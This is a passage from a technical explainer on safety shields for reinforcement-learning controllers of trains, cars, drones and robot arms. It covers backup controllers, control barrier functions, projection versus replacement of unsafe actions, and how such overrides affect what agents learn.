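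The proof uses a function V that measures how far the machine is from balance. A computer searches for a level ε such that every state with V at most ε meets the safety requirement and the holding law never increases V from there. A machine that enters this region therefore stays in it. The computer proves that an expression cannot be negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

The region where a holding law keeps the machine safe has to be larger than a set of single points, because an infinitesimal disturbance can push the machine out of such a set, as Hobbs and colleagues note. A shield with only a holding law would still confine the machine to this small region. When Bastani removed the recovery law from the cart-pole's backup, the cart stayed safe but hardly moved.

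A shield can also carry several backup controllers, and a state is recoverable if any one of them works. The car 45 metres from the van would be in a recoverable state if it could swerve as well as brake. Hobbs and colleagues report that the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which keeps aircraft from hitting each other, considers nine manoeuvres. A popular rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre is left and start it just before it is too late. An ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft also provides for several recovery functions. How best to design them is still a research question, partly because an aircraft may have to avoid the ground and another aircraft at once.

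A shield with several backups must keep track of which one passed the check. A car that starts to swerve and then switches to braking may hit the van, even though completing either manoeuvre would have been safe. The induction holds only if the shield continues with the backup it simulated, or simulates another from the new state before switching to it.

Park and colleagues' filter creates new backups in every cycle. It draws many random sequences of commands that end with the robot at rest and simulates each from the state the agent's action would produce. If at least one sequence avoids all collisions, the filter passes the action and stores the safest sequence. If none does, it sends the next command from the sequence it stored earlier. The robot has stopped by the end of that sequence, and a further command holds it still. The safety proof is again by induction and requires the agent's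 first action to pass the check.

Random sampling cannot make this filter unsafe, but it can make the filter reject a good action, because a safe sequence may exist that the filter did not draw. Park and colleagues give a probabilistic bound on the chance that another draw would have found one. If one sequence in a hundred were safe, for example, 459 draws would all miss about 1 per cent of the time. The bound applies to the distribution from which the filter draws, so there may still be a safe sequence that this distribution rarely produces.

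### Why an unproved network can serve as a backup

A trained neural network can serve as the recovery law even if nobody has proved anything about it. The shield simulates what the network would do from the state being checked, and accepts the agent's action only if the simulated machine reaches safety. If the network recovers badly, more simulations fail, so the set of recoverable states shrinks and the shield intervenes earlier, but it still blocks unsafe actions.

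In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2025) start with several hand-designed backup controllers, each able to keep the system safe within a small region, and train a network as an additional backup. Their theorem guarantees safety however poorly the network performs at the start. As the network improves, the set of states the backups can recover from grows, so the agent can explore more of the state space. They demonstrated the method on an inverted pendulum, which is a far simpler system than a vehicle in traffic.

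Yun and colleagues call their version PS2-RL. They prove only that a simple controller can hold the machine within a small region, and they train a network to reach that region. The reward is zero if the network fails and β^N if it arrives safely after N steps, where β is less than one, so training favours the quickest safe recovery. A shield built on this backup then moves each of the agent's actions to the nearest permitted one. The theorem guarantees safety for any agent, provided that it starts in a recoverable state, the model of the machine is exact and the controller acts fast enough. Testing is needed to find how much of the state space the network can recover from.

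In one test, a simulated drone was meant to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross. The trained backup could recover from 84 per cent of the states relevant to the task, and a hand-designed one from 60 per cent. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69.3 and 35.5 per cent. The trained backup also kept the drone closer to its intended path, reducing its typical distance from it from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. It made no measurable difference to safety, because the drone never crossed the ceiling with either backup in 10,000 episodes.

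Yun and colleagues could compare the backup with the viability kernel for the vehicle in its lane, which has only three state variables. With a longer horizon than in the main test, the trained backup recovered from 98 per cent of the states in the kernel, measured on a single slice of the state space at a speed of 5 metres per second. They had no such benchmark for the drone, which has ten state variables.

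A trained network can also replace simulation of the backup controller. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed linear quadratic regulator as the backup and trains a network to mark the states from which that backup is safe. The network gives each state a number, and states with a number of zero or less are certified. A separate program then tries to prove, for the whole state space, that every certified state meets the safety requirement and that one step of the backup from a certified state always leads to another certified state. The researchers train the network further on any counterexample the program finds. Once the proof succeeds, the shield only has to simulate the agent's action for one step and evaluate the network.

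The certificate does not cover every recoverable state. Clement and colleagues counted the states from which the backup stayed safe for 100 steps and measured the share that the certificate covered. The average was 97 per cent for a pendulum with two state variables, 70 per cent for a robot arm with six, and 45 per cent for the cart-pole. A shield for the cart-pole would therefore overrule the agent in many states where the backup could still have kept the system safe.

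The proof also concerns a neural network model of the machine under its backup controller, and the theorem assumes that this model is exact in every certified state. The theorem implies that the backup alone should keep a car safe if it starts from a certified state. In a test with a simulated miniature racing car, however, the car collided in four of five runs using only the backup, so those runs must not have met the theorem's conditions. For example, the verified model keeps the width of the free corridor constant, whereas the simulation included obstacles, a steering delay and disturbances.

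The shielded car had no collisions in the same five set-ups, while the unshielded controller collided in all of them. The shielded car also braked when the predicted state was not certified, and the theorem does not cover that response. The result is therefore test evidence rather than a guarantee from the theorem, and five runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 45 per cent. The researchers also drove a real one-tenth-scale car around six obstacles without a collision.

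### When standing still is not safe

These proofs all depend on a lasting safe state at the end of the backup's path. A fixed-wing aircraft circles instead of stopping, but it can do so only until its fuel runs out, so somebody has to take over before then. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that can stay safely near another one in orbit without using fuel. With its engines off and the right starting speed, it follows an ellipse around the other one, and any such ellipse that stays beyond the minimum distance is a lasting safe state.

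A backup can also be the wrong response. The requirements for the F-16's ground-collision system put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. The system must not pull the aircraft up during landing or aerial refuelling, or at speeds too low for the manoeuvre.

Cutting the power and applying the brakes is usually a sensible emergency stop for a robot arm bolted to the floor. But a walking robot or humanoid that loses power while standing falls over, possibly onto someone. Bastani proposes standing upright under active control as the end state for walking robots. This works well after a bad command from the agent but not after a power failure, because it requires working motors, sensors and software. A robot can stay crouched or seated without power, but it needs power to move into that position.

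Standing still also fails if something else is approaching. Fraichard calculates the gap a robot on a line needs when an object comes towards it at constant speed. The robot has to brake, reverse and match the object's speed, which requires a gap of (v + w)²/2a metres, where v is the robot's speed, w the object's speed and a the robot's maximum acceleration. If v and w are both 1 m/s and a is 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 metres, compared with half a metre for a stationary object. It also needs free space behind it for as long as the object keeps coming.

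Robot designers often settle for a weaker guarantee called passive motion safety, which means that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. They then rely on others to avoid the robot. Fraichard conjectured that museum guide robots such as RHINO had avoided collisions only because visitors got out of their way. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, explain that a strict rule is also impractical in crowds, because so many states may lead to an inevitable collision that the robot has to stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision and accept some risk.

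On 17 November 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi became stranded on the rails at a crossing, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. With the gates down and the warning lights flashing, it reversed through the gate arm to clear the tracks. This damaged the barrier, but no train was reported to have hit the car. Whatever made the car stop, staying on the tracks with the brakes on was one of the most dangerous things it could do, and breaking the barrier was the better choice.

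Other halts have blocked traffic. Motor1.com's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who waited behind two Waymos at a junction for 50 minutes before she called the police. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling Waymos ran out of battery in holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. A car waiting with its systems on gradually drains the battery it needs to move away, so even a stop that seems harmless may not remain a safe state. Designers also cannot list every bad place to stop in advance. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they have no script for.

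A shield can exclude unsafe stopping places from the lasting safe states if designers can list them. A car standing on a railway crossing then no longer counts as safe, and the simulated backup has to end somewhere else. This makes braking inadequate as the only backup. As the car approaches the crossing, the point where full braking would stop it reaches the rails before the car does. With short control cycles, the shield would stop the car before the crossing every time, and the car would never get across.

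The car needs a second backup that drives on and stops on the far side. A 5-metre car that crosses at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² once its rear has cleared the rails stops with its front 15 metres beyond them. A shield with both backups would let the car enter only if those 15 metres are free, much as human drivers learn not to enter a crossing until the exit is clear. The guarantee then depends on the space staying free until the car arrives.

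## Replacing an action or projecting it onto the permitted set

When a shield rejects an action, it has to send another command to the motors and brakes. Most of the shields described so far send the backup controller's command. If the agent proposes accelerating when the train only has room to coast, these shields make the train brake fully, even though coasting would also be safe and is closer to what the agent proposed.

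Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort overrides into three kinds. All use a check φ(s, a), which is 1 if the shield has verified that action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The permitted set contains every action with φ(s, a) = 1. It never contains an unsafe action, but it may leave out some safe ones because the check can be cautious.

*Replacement* sends the proposed action a if φ(s, a) = 1, and otherwise sends a substitute from the permitted set. *Projection* solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

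minimise dist(a, â) over all actions â with φ(s, â) = 1.

Projection leaves a proposed action unchanged if it is already permitted, because its distance from itself is zero. *Masking* acts earlier, by letting the agent choose only from the permitted set.

Replacement needs the least computation because the shield only has to check the proposed action and have one action that is known to be safe. The substitute is usually the backup controller's command, though a shield with enough time can compute the permitted set and pick an action from it at random. Krasowski and colleagues describe a variant by Alshiekh and colleagues in which the agent ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked one that passes.

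Projection has to search the permitted set, so it needs a usable description of the set's boundary. It also needs a measure of distance between actions, and there may be no sensible one for a list of options such as "overtake" and "turn off". Even for numerical commands, the designer has to decide how many degrees of steering count as much as 1 m/s² of braking, and this choice affects which action is nearest.

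Masking requires the whole permitted set, or a large part of it, before the agent chooses. If there are only a few possible actions, the shield can check each one. Suppose a policy would accelerate with probability 0.5, coast with 0.3 and brake with 0.2. If the mask removes acceleration, the probabilities of coasting and braking rise proportionally to 0.6 and 0.4. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the agent's full range of commands to fit inside the permitted range. This changes almost every command, including those that were already safe.

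### The nearest action for the train

For the train, projection minimises |â − a| subject to the stopping check

x + vT + âT²/2 + (v + âT)²/2B ≤ e,

with â between full braking, −B, and the strongest acceleration, A. A higher acceleration always needs more track, so the permitted values form an unbroken range from −B up to some limit. Projection lowers the proposal to that limit if it is higher.

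At 20 m/s, with B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 second, the left side of the check comes to x + 220 + 20.5â + 0.5â². Setting this equal to e gives the limit. If the agent proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m/s², the two overrides compare as follows:

| Track left (m) | Stopping-distance margin (m) | Replacement (m/s²) | Projection (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 20 | −1 | 0 |
| 215 | 15 | −1 | −0.245 |
| 200 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

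With 200 metres left, only full braking passes the check, so projection gives the backup controller's own command.

The projection problem always has a solution while the invariant holds, because the permitted set always contains full braking, which leaves the margin unchanged and so passes the check.

The two overrides also differ over a whole stop. Suppose the train has 215 metres left and the agent proposes to accelerate in every cycle. Projection uses up the 15-metre margin in the first second and brakes fully from then on, so the train stops after about 20.75 seconds. Replacement brakes from 20 to 9 m/s before a proposal to accelerate passes the check. It then alternates between long spells of braking and single seconds of acceleration, and the train stops after 23 seconds. Both trains stop exactly at the stopping point. Projection is faster and smoother, but it leaves no margin for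 model error during nearly the whole stop.

A proved control envelope can serve as the permitted set. "Projecting onto control laws" means choosing, in each state, the action in the envelope nearest to the agent's proposal. The agent and the projection together form a control law that stays inside the envelope, and the proof already covers every such law. The optimisation program doesn't need its own proof, as long as the shield checks its output and brakes fully if the output fails the check.

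### Control barrier functions

Many projection methods limit how fast the margin may shrink at each instant, instead of calculating where the train will be at the end of the cycle. Write the stopping-distance margin as h = e − x − v²/2B. If u is the train's acceleration, h changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v − vu/B = −v(1 + u/B).

The rule is that h may not fall faster than αh, where α is a positive constant, so −v(1 + u/B) ≥ −αh. For v > 0, dividing by v and rearranging gives

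u ≤ B(αh/v − 1).

The limit is full braking, −B, when the margin is zero and higher when the margin is positive, so full braking always satisfies the rule. This makes h a *control barrier function*, meaning that in every state of the safe set, some available command keeps h from falling faster than the rule allows. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) states the theorem that a controller keeps the machine in the safe set if it obeys the rule throughout that set and its commands do not change too abruptly from one state to the next.

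The constant α determines how early the filter intervenes. If α is 0.1 per second, the margin can shrink by at most about 10 per cent a second, so 100 metres of margin cannot fall below about 37 metres in ten seconds. The train may coast only while αh is at least v. At 20 m/s, the filter therefore starts to slow a coasting train 400 metres from the stopping point if α is 0.1, but only 220 metres from it if α is 1. The smaller value gives a gentler stop but restricts the agent more. In the general definition, which Schoellig and colleagues also give, α(h) can be any continuous, strictly increasing function that is zero at h = 0.

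A machine usually has several constraints. A speed limit for the train, for example, gives a second barrier function, the limit minus v, which requires u ≤ α(limit − v). Because the train has only one command, u, the filter caps it at the lower of the two bounds. A car has at least two commands, steering and braking, and a constraint may involve both. If the commands enter the equations of motion linearly, each barrier function gives a linear inequality. Finding the nearest permitted command then means minimising a squared distance subject to these inequalities, which is a *quadratic program*. Computers can solve small quadratic programs within milliseconds.

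*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combines such a program with model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the machine. It uses only barrier functions that are linear in the state. A time headway has this form, but the stopping-distance margin doesn't, because it contains v².

### The extra margin between samples

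The barrier rule limits how fast the margin shrinks at one instant, but a real shield chooses a command and holds it for a cycle. Suppose the train has 230 metres left, which makes h 30 metres, and α is 1 per second. The formula permits an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². The exact check requires 230.375 metres for this action, so after one second the train could not stop without overrunning by 37.5 centimetres. This happens because the margin shrinks at the permitted 30 metres per second only at the start of the cycle, then shrinks faster as the train speeds up.

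A larger α makes the error much worse. With 215 metres left and α = 2, the formula also permits 0.5 m/s², and the train would overrun by about 15 metres. The rule sets no limit on a stationary train's acceleration, because its margin is constant while it isn't moving. A train standing 10 centimetres before its stopping point could therefore accelerate for a second, and would overrun by 27.5 centimetres.

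Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, correct for this by tightening the rule. One of their methods bounds how much the rate of change of h can vary within a cycle. For the train accelerating at 0.5 m/s², the rate at which the margin shrinks increases by 0.75 m/s each second, so over one second the margin shrinks by 0.375 metres more than it would at the initial rate. Adding this to the requirement gives 230.375 metres, the exact answer.

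The correction also shrinks the region in which the rule can be satisfied. If the margin is less than 0.375 metres, the tightened rule requires more than full braking, and the quadratic program has no solution. The shield must then fall back on full braking, which is still safe. Breeden and colleagues call this lost strip the physical margin. With this method, its width grows with the square of the cycle length, so a cycle of a tenth of a second would reduce the train's strip to less than 4 millimetres. In simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and of a spacecraft turning, their methods completed tasks that an earlier, more cautious correction made impossible.

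*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares h at the start and end of the cycle and adds an allowance, proportional to the cycle length, for what can happen in between. Without such an allowance, the guarantee is weaker. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the errors from holding commands are small enough, the machine stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe set. For the train, this would mean a short, bounded overrun.

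The stopping check in the worked example needs no such allowance, because it contains the solution of the equations of motion for the whole cycle. For machines whose equations have no convenient solution, engineers must either add a correction or use very short cycles. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) mentions an earlier aircraft simulation that had to run at 200 steps per second to avoid collisions.

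### Simulated and optimised stopping trajectories

The formula for h was easy to find because a braking train obeys a simple equation. For most machines, nobody knows a suitable barrier function, particularly when motors and brakes have limits. A *backup control barrier function* avoids this problem by simulating the backup controller, as model predictive shielding does, and using the simulated path to correct the agent's action instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

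In each cycle the filter simulates the backup controller from the present state for long enough to reach a lasting safe state. It then calculates how a small change in the present state would shift each point on the simulated path, and from this how the next command would affect every later moment of the stop. The command must not reduce the safety margin at any point on the path faster than α allows, and the path must still end in a lasting safe state. A quadratic program finds the nearest command that meets these conditions.

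In the train's simulated path, it brakes to a full stop. The distance to the stopping point is smallest when the train comes to rest, where it equals e − x − v²/2B. The simulation therefore reproduces the stopping-distance margin without anyone having to derive the formula.

Working out how the path shifts takes a lot of computation. The usual method solves n + n² differential equations for a machine with n state variables, or 110 for a drone with ten. Rabiee and Safari work backwards along the path, which requires only 2n equations, or 20 for the drone. They also account for the gaps between the points on the path that a computer checks. If the points are a tenth of a second apart and a robot moves at no more than 2 m/s, no part of the path is more than 10 centimetres from a checked point, so the filter can add 10 centimetres to the required clearance. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data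 Systems with Input Delays* (2020) adds that the simulated backup controller must hold each command for a full cycle, as the real one will.

A *predictive safety filter* plans the stop itself instead of using a fixed backup controller. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's version, which Krasowski and colleagues describe, the filter searches for a sequence of commands that keeps the machine safe and ends in a lasting safe state. Among all such sequences, it picks one whose first command is as close as possible to the agent's proposal. It sends that command and, like Park and colleagues' filter, stores the rest as a fallback for cycles in which the search fails. The machine therefore always has a safe plan, provided that the model is exact and the first search succeeds.

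Such a filter can find manoeuvres that no engineer programmed. The car 45 metres from the stationary van can no longer stop in time, but the search could find a swerve. However, the filter has to solve a harder optimisation problem. Moving obstacles can also change which end states are safe, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee in that case. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2023) add in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection Using Reachability Analysis* that, for nonlinear machines, the search often cannot directly account for disturbances and measurement errors.

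Projection does not always interfere less than replacement. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a backup control barrier function with two replacement methods, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. Model predictive shielding checks whether the backup controller could safely take over after one more cycle. Gatekeeper checks whether it could do so at some moment within a longer period.

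In the first task, a simulated robot had to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup controller drove the robot into a side pocket. The barrier-function filter left the original command unchanged in 28.8 per cent of steps, model predictive shielding in 55.3 per cent and gatekeeper in 87.5 per cent. Only gatekeeper let the robot reach its goal. The other two kept sending it back to the pocket because, at each step, they checked only whether the robot could still retreat, not whether it could soon reach the goal and be safe there.

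These percentages measure how often a filter changed a command but not by how much, so they favour replacement somewhat. In a second task, a car on a five-lane road, all three methods reached the goal, with 60.8, 67.5 and 100 per cent of commands unchanged. Kim and colleagues ran each task only five times. Gatekeeper also has to predict what the controller it supervises will do over the next several seconds. That was easy here because the controllers were conventional programs that the filter could simulate. Predicting the behaviour of a neural network that reacts to camera images would be much harder.

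### When constraints conflict

Two barrier functions can each be valid yet have no permitted action in common. If a car must brake at 6 m/s² or more to avoid the car in front, but at no more than 4 m/s² to avoid being hit from behind, the quadratic program has no solution. Squires and colleagues prove that engineers can combine several barrier functions if, in every state, some action satisfies all of them. In their aircraft example, an aircraft at minimum speed with its nose too high may lose speed even at full thrust. No command can then keep it above the minimum speed, so the designer has to limit speed and pitch together.

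Cheng and colleagues let the program break the barrier rule by an amount ε, with a very large penalty (they suggest a factor of about 10¹²). The program can then return a command even when the rule conflicts with the motor limits, but the guarantee is weaker. If the rule lets h lose at most a fraction η of its value per step, the machine is only guaranteed to stay within ε/η of the safe set. With η = 0.1 and a largest violation of half a metre, it could overrun by 5 metres. It is therefore better to allow slack in less important constraints, such as comfort, than in the stopping rule.

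Gacsi and colleagues studied the conflict between braking hard and keeping a car from spinning. If the left wheels are on dry asphalt and the right wheels on ice, braking as hard as possible on both sides turns the car and can make it spin. Braking equally on both sides prevents this but leaves most of the grip on the dry side unused. Suppose dry asphalt allows a deceleration of 8 m/s² and ice allows 1 m/s², and each side carries half the car's weight. From 20 m/s, the car needs about 44 metres to stop if each side brakes at its limit, and 200 metres if both sides brake only as hard as the ice allows.

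Their filter compromises by keeping the car's rate of turning and sideways slip within safe bounds, without forcing them to zero. It uses a backup control barrier function, starts from the hardest possible braking, and reduces it only as far as the bounds require. They tested it in simulation on a four-wheel model, and it assumes that the driver's steering changes slowly. The filter guarantees that the car doesn't spin, but it doesn't guarantee a stopping distance. A shield that must also guarantee the stop therefore has to calculate the braking distance from the deceleration that remains after the correction, because using the tyres' maximum grip would underestimate the distance.

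### Permitted sets that are not convex

A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The train's permitted accelerations form a convex set, because every value between two permitted ones is also permitted. The permitted steering commands of a car approaching a pillar may not form a convex set, because the car can pass on the left or right but not go straight on. A small change in the agent's proposal can then switch the nearest permitted action from one side to the other, and an optimiser that improves its answer in small steps may get stuck on the wrong side.

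Kochdumper and colleagues can still find the nearest action in such cases. Their method calculates all the places the machine could reach with any available action, and tracks which action leads where. It enlarges each obstacle to allow for disturbances and measurement errors, then works out which actions would lead into it. A point is outside an obstacle with flat sides if it lies beyond at least one of those sides. The optimiser must therefore choose a side as well as an action, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. Such programs can take much longer to solve than quadratic ones.

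Squires and colleagues tested whether finding the nearest permitted action is worth the effort. They trained agents on two simulated non-convex problems. In one, a small aircraft flew through five waypoints while staying within limits on speed, pitch and altitude. In the other, a car on a two-lane road tried to travel at 70 miles per hour behind other cars that changed speed at random. It could follow the car in the left or right lane, or change lanes if it was far enough behind both, so its permitted set could consist of separate pieces.

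The car's barrier function requires a minimum gap between the points where the car and the one in front would stop if both braked. The guarantee assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 2.87 m/s², far below what a real car can do in an emergency.

They compared three overrides:

- *Single* is plain replacement. It always sends the same kind of safe action, which for the car means braking and steering parallel to the road.
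- *Line* searches the straight line between the agent's proposal and this safe action, and sends the permitted action it finds closest to the proposal.
- *Lag* trains a second neural network to produce safe actions close to the proposal. Because this network sometimes produces an unsafe action, the program also runs the line search and uses its result where necessary.

None of the three overrides led to a safety violation. In the aircraft task, every learning method without a barrier function had at least 10,000 unsafe episodes during training. The three overrides earned almost the same reward in this task, although Single's actions were much further from the agent's proposals. Squires and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to avoid triggering the override. In the car task, Lag earned more than Single, but Single matched the best of the ordinary learning methods. Training was faster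 with Single than with Lag, by 1.7 times for the aircraft and 3 times for the car.

A precise projection is therefore not always worthwhile when the agent trains with the override in place. Squires and colleagues add that people can predict a fixed response, such as braking at a known rate, more easily than the output of a second network. Their results come from five training runs per method in two simulations. They provide little evidence about agents that are first given a shield after training.

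### When the nearest action disrupts the task

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with robot arms controlled by diffusion policies, networks that learn from human demonstrations and produce a short sequence of movements by gradually refining random noise. The demonstrations contained no interventions by a shield. When a person's hand comes close, a barrier-function filter picks the nearest safe movement, which often pushes the arm sideways. Even a small correction can bring the arm into a position that never occurred in the demonstrations, and the policy may be unable to continue from there.

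Their alternative, path-consistent filtering, keeps the arm on its intended path and changes only its speed. It works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a sequence of movements, and a planner turns it into the fastest smooth motion through the same points that respects the limits of the joints.
2. The filter takes the next short piece of this motion and adds a stop along the same path.
3. It calculates all the space that the arm could occupy during this time and all the space that the person could reach, allowing for measurement errors and delays.
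4. If the safety requirement holds throughout, the arm carries out the next piece. Otherwise, it follows the last stopping motion that passed the check.

The filter can repeat this check a thousand times a second. The safety proof uses the same induction as for the train, because the arm always has a verified stop available. The researchers gave the policy camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so that slowing the arm would not produce inputs unlike those in the policy's training data.

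There were two safety requirements for the arm. The stricter one was that the arm had to be at rest whenever contact was possible. The other allowed contact if the arm's kinetic energy was below a threshold for the part of the body it might hit. The threshold was 0.265 joules for free contact with a hand and 0.001 joules near the eye.

In simulation, the arm had to complete three handling tasks while a ball moved across the table. Over 100 attempts per task, path-consistent filtering succeeded in 69 per cent of attempts on average under the stricter requirement and 72 per cent under the other. The barrier-function filter succeeded in 4 per cent. The same set-up with the filter switched off succeeded in 70 per cent, so braking along the path barely affected the success rate. A different controller without any protection reached 91 per cent. The researchers attributed most of that gap to small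 errors in converting gripper movements into joint angles.

The researchers then tested the filters on a real robot arm that sorted red blocks into a box while a person took away the green ones. Path-consistent filtering succeeded in 80 per cent of 30 attempts, compared with 43 per cent for the barrier-function filter and 77 per cent with no filter. It also took less computing time per step (0.20 milliseconds compared with 0.64). Recordings of the arm's position show that the barrier-function filter often pushed it out of the region covered by the demonstrations.

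Across this task and three other policy-task combinations, in which the arm took blocks from a person's hand or fed a model head, the average success rate was 80 per cent with path-consistent filtering and 79 per cent without it. The arm never violated the safety requirement with the filter, but without it did so in 56 per cent of time steps and at least once in every attempt.

The comparison on real hardware covers one task and one barrier-function filter, and a filter that measured distance differently might have done better. Path-consistent filtering can slow or stop the arm but cannot steer it around an obstacle, so if an object stays on the intended path, the arm stops and waits until the policy proposes a different path. This weakness did not show up in the sorting task, and Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

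## How a shield changes what the agent learns

A learning agent improves by linking its actions to the rewards that follow them. An override breaks this link, because the agent proposed one action and the machine carried out another. The training program has to decide what to put in the agent's record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four schemes:

- record the proposed action
- record the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward
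- record the executed action
- make two entries, one for the proposed action with a penalty and one for the executed action

In every scheme, the next state and the reward before any penalty are the ones that the executed action produced.

### What the agent infers from its record

Suppose the train is again running at 20 m/s with 215 metres left, and the agent loses one point per second of travel. A projecting shield turns any proposal above −0.245 m/s² into −0.245 m/s², which is gentle braking. If the agent then proposes full braking in every later cycle, the train stops after 20.75 seconds. Suppose also that the penalty, where there is one, is the square of the difference between the proposed and the executed acceleration. Three proposals then score as follows:

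| Proposed (m/s²) | Executed (m/s²) | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.245 | −20.75 | −21.31 |
| 0 | −0.245 | −20.75 | −20.81 |
| −0.245 | −0.245 | −20.75 | −20.75 |

An agent that records its proposals without a penalty learns that all three proposals are equally good, which is true as long as the shield is there. In effect, the agent is learning to drive a train that cannot accelerate at this point on the line. With the penalty, the agent learns that −0.245 is the best of the three, and that 0 is closer to it than 0.5 is.

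An agent that records executed actions learns that braking at 0.245 m/s² in this state stops the train in 20.75 seconds. But it has no record of accelerating at 0.5 m/s² in the same state, so it has to guess that action's value from other entries. If the guess is too high, the agent will keep proposing the action.

If the shield instead replaces a proposal to accelerate with full braking, the train usually loses time. An agent that records its proposals therefore has a reason to avoid overrides, even without an explicit penalty.

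The best scheme also depends on the learning algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms, such as the widely used PPO, make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. They assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions, which is false for any action that the shield chose. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as TD3 and SAC, can also learn from actions that the current policy did not choose.

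### The first broad comparison

Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare replacement, projection and masking on the same tasks. The two tasks were to balance a pendulum upright and to hold a simulated drone, which could move only in a vertical plane, at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times. All the shields used the same set of safe states. In the main comparison, replacement drew a random action from the permitted set instead of using a backup controller.

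No shielded agent violated the safety requirement. Without a shield, three of the five algorithms produced drone controllers with violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent in the final tests. Most combinations did about equally well on the pendulum because it was so easy, but the differences were clearer on the drone. The table gives the average reward in tests, where values closer to zero are better, and the share of steps in which the shield changed the action. These agents recorded the actions they proposed and were not penalised when the shield changed them.

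| Algorithm | Reward, projection | Steps changed | Reward, replacement | Steps changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.25 | 26% | −0.19 | 12% |
| SAC | −0.20 | 52% | −0.15 | 5% |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.34 | 46% | −0.13 | 2% |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.31 | 47% | −0.39 | 23% |

Replacement did best on average over the five algorithms, but projection beat it with continuous PPO, and masking beat both with TD3, at −0.16. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection puts the action on the edge of the permitted set, which often leaves a smaller permitted set in the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row leave the agent few actions to choose from. A random safe action is more likely to lead back to the middle of the safe region.

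The recording scheme mattered as much as the type of override. Adding a penalty gave the highest average reward and the fewest overrides, for both replacement and projection. For example, with discrete PPO and a backup controller as the replacement, the penalty improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.19 and cut the share of steps the shield changed from 41 to 1 per cent. Recording executed actions made PPO perform much worse, as expected for an on-policy algorithm. With discrete actions and random replacement, the reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the shield changed 82 per cent of steps instead of 2. Recording executed actions made almost no difference to TD3 or SAC.

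Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a point in the middle of the safe region, so doing the task well also helps it avoid overrides, which favours penalties. But a train that has to arrive quickly, or a robot whose shortest path passes close to an obstacle, does best near the edge of the safe region. Krasowski and colleagues also left open why agents trained with projection and no penalty learned so poorly, and whether the learning algorithm needs a correction when a shield changes the agent's actions.

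### Action aliasing

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to what they call *action aliasing*, where several proposed actions result in the same executed action. The three proposals in the train example are aliased because the train brakes at 0.245 m/s² whichever one the agent makes.

Many algorithms for continuous actions train a policy network and a second network, the *critic*, which estimates the total reward that will follow an action. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy a little in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. But a perfect critic gives the same estimate for all aliased proposals, so its slope there is zero and the algorithm has no direction in which to move the policy.

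This does no harm if the executed action is the best one. But braking at 0.5 m/s² now might score better than braking at 0.245 m/s² because it avoids hard braking later, which passengers dislike. An agent that proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² cannot discover this through small adjustments. Lowering the proposal to 0.4 or 0.3 m/s² changes nothing. The score improves only once the proposal falls below −0.245 m/s², and the agent has to reach that range by a random trial.

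When an action has several components, projection removes the signal only in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the permitted set. If a shield limits only a car's acceleration, for example, the agent can still learn which steering command is better. Where two limits meet in a corner, projection moves a wedge of proposals to the corner, and the agent can lose the signal in both directions. Replacement with a fixed command gives even more proposals the same result, since it treats all rejected proposals in a given state alike. But the reward then usually jumps more at the edge of the permitted set, so the agent learns more from a random trial that crosses it.

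### Projection in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training with a projection. The simpler one treats the shield as part of the environment. The agent records its proposals, and the critic has to discover the effect of the shield from the data. The alternative treats the projection as the last layer of the policy network. The critic then judges only executed actions, and the program calculates how each parameter θ of the network affects the executed action â through the proposal a:

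∂Q/∂θ = (∂Q/∂â) · (∂â/∂a) · (∂a/∂θ),

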